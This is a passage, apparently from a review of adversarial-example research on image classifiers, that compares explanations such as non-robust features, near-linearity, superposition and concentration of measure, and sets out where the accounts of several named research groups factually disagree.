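| Non-robust features | The result depends on which frequencies predict the label | Fits the differences between datasets |

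The earlier superposition example gives a rough estimate of how much smoothing would weaken the attack. Overlaps with other features contribute 4 of the total of 5. If the target feature is smooth and only a quarter of the overlap contribution comes from smooth features, the attacker's advantage falls from 2.24 to $\sqrt{1+1} = 1.41$, so the attack would be weaker but would still work.

### Where the explanations really conflict

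Several explanations describe the same failure at different levels. A non-robust feature can be a direction in which the data vary little, so a small perturbation reverses it. If the network is nearly linear, an attacker can find that perturbation from the gradient, and superposition may amplify its effect inside the network. Concentration of measure could limit robustness even for a classifier with none of these problems.

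The main factual dispute is whether the perturbation contains information about the target class. A tilt along a useless direction, a quirk of one network and pure interference all imply that it doesn't. For ordinary PGD at the budgets tested so far, relabelled training with shifted targets is strong evidence that it does. The question is still open for the smallest budgets, because Crawford and colleagues ran that test on specially constructed perturbations, not on the low-scoring ones that ordinary PGD found at 1 level.

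Li and colleagues disagree with Ilyas and colleagues mostly about what should count as a real feature. Both groups find that non-robust patterns help a supervised network classify ordinary images. Li and colleagues also disagree with Crawford and colleagues, but over the factual question of why networks trained on robust images are still vulnerable. A method that stopped networks from relearning non-robust features from those images should close most of the gap with adversarial training if Crawford and colleagues are right, but leave a large gap if Li and colleagues are right.
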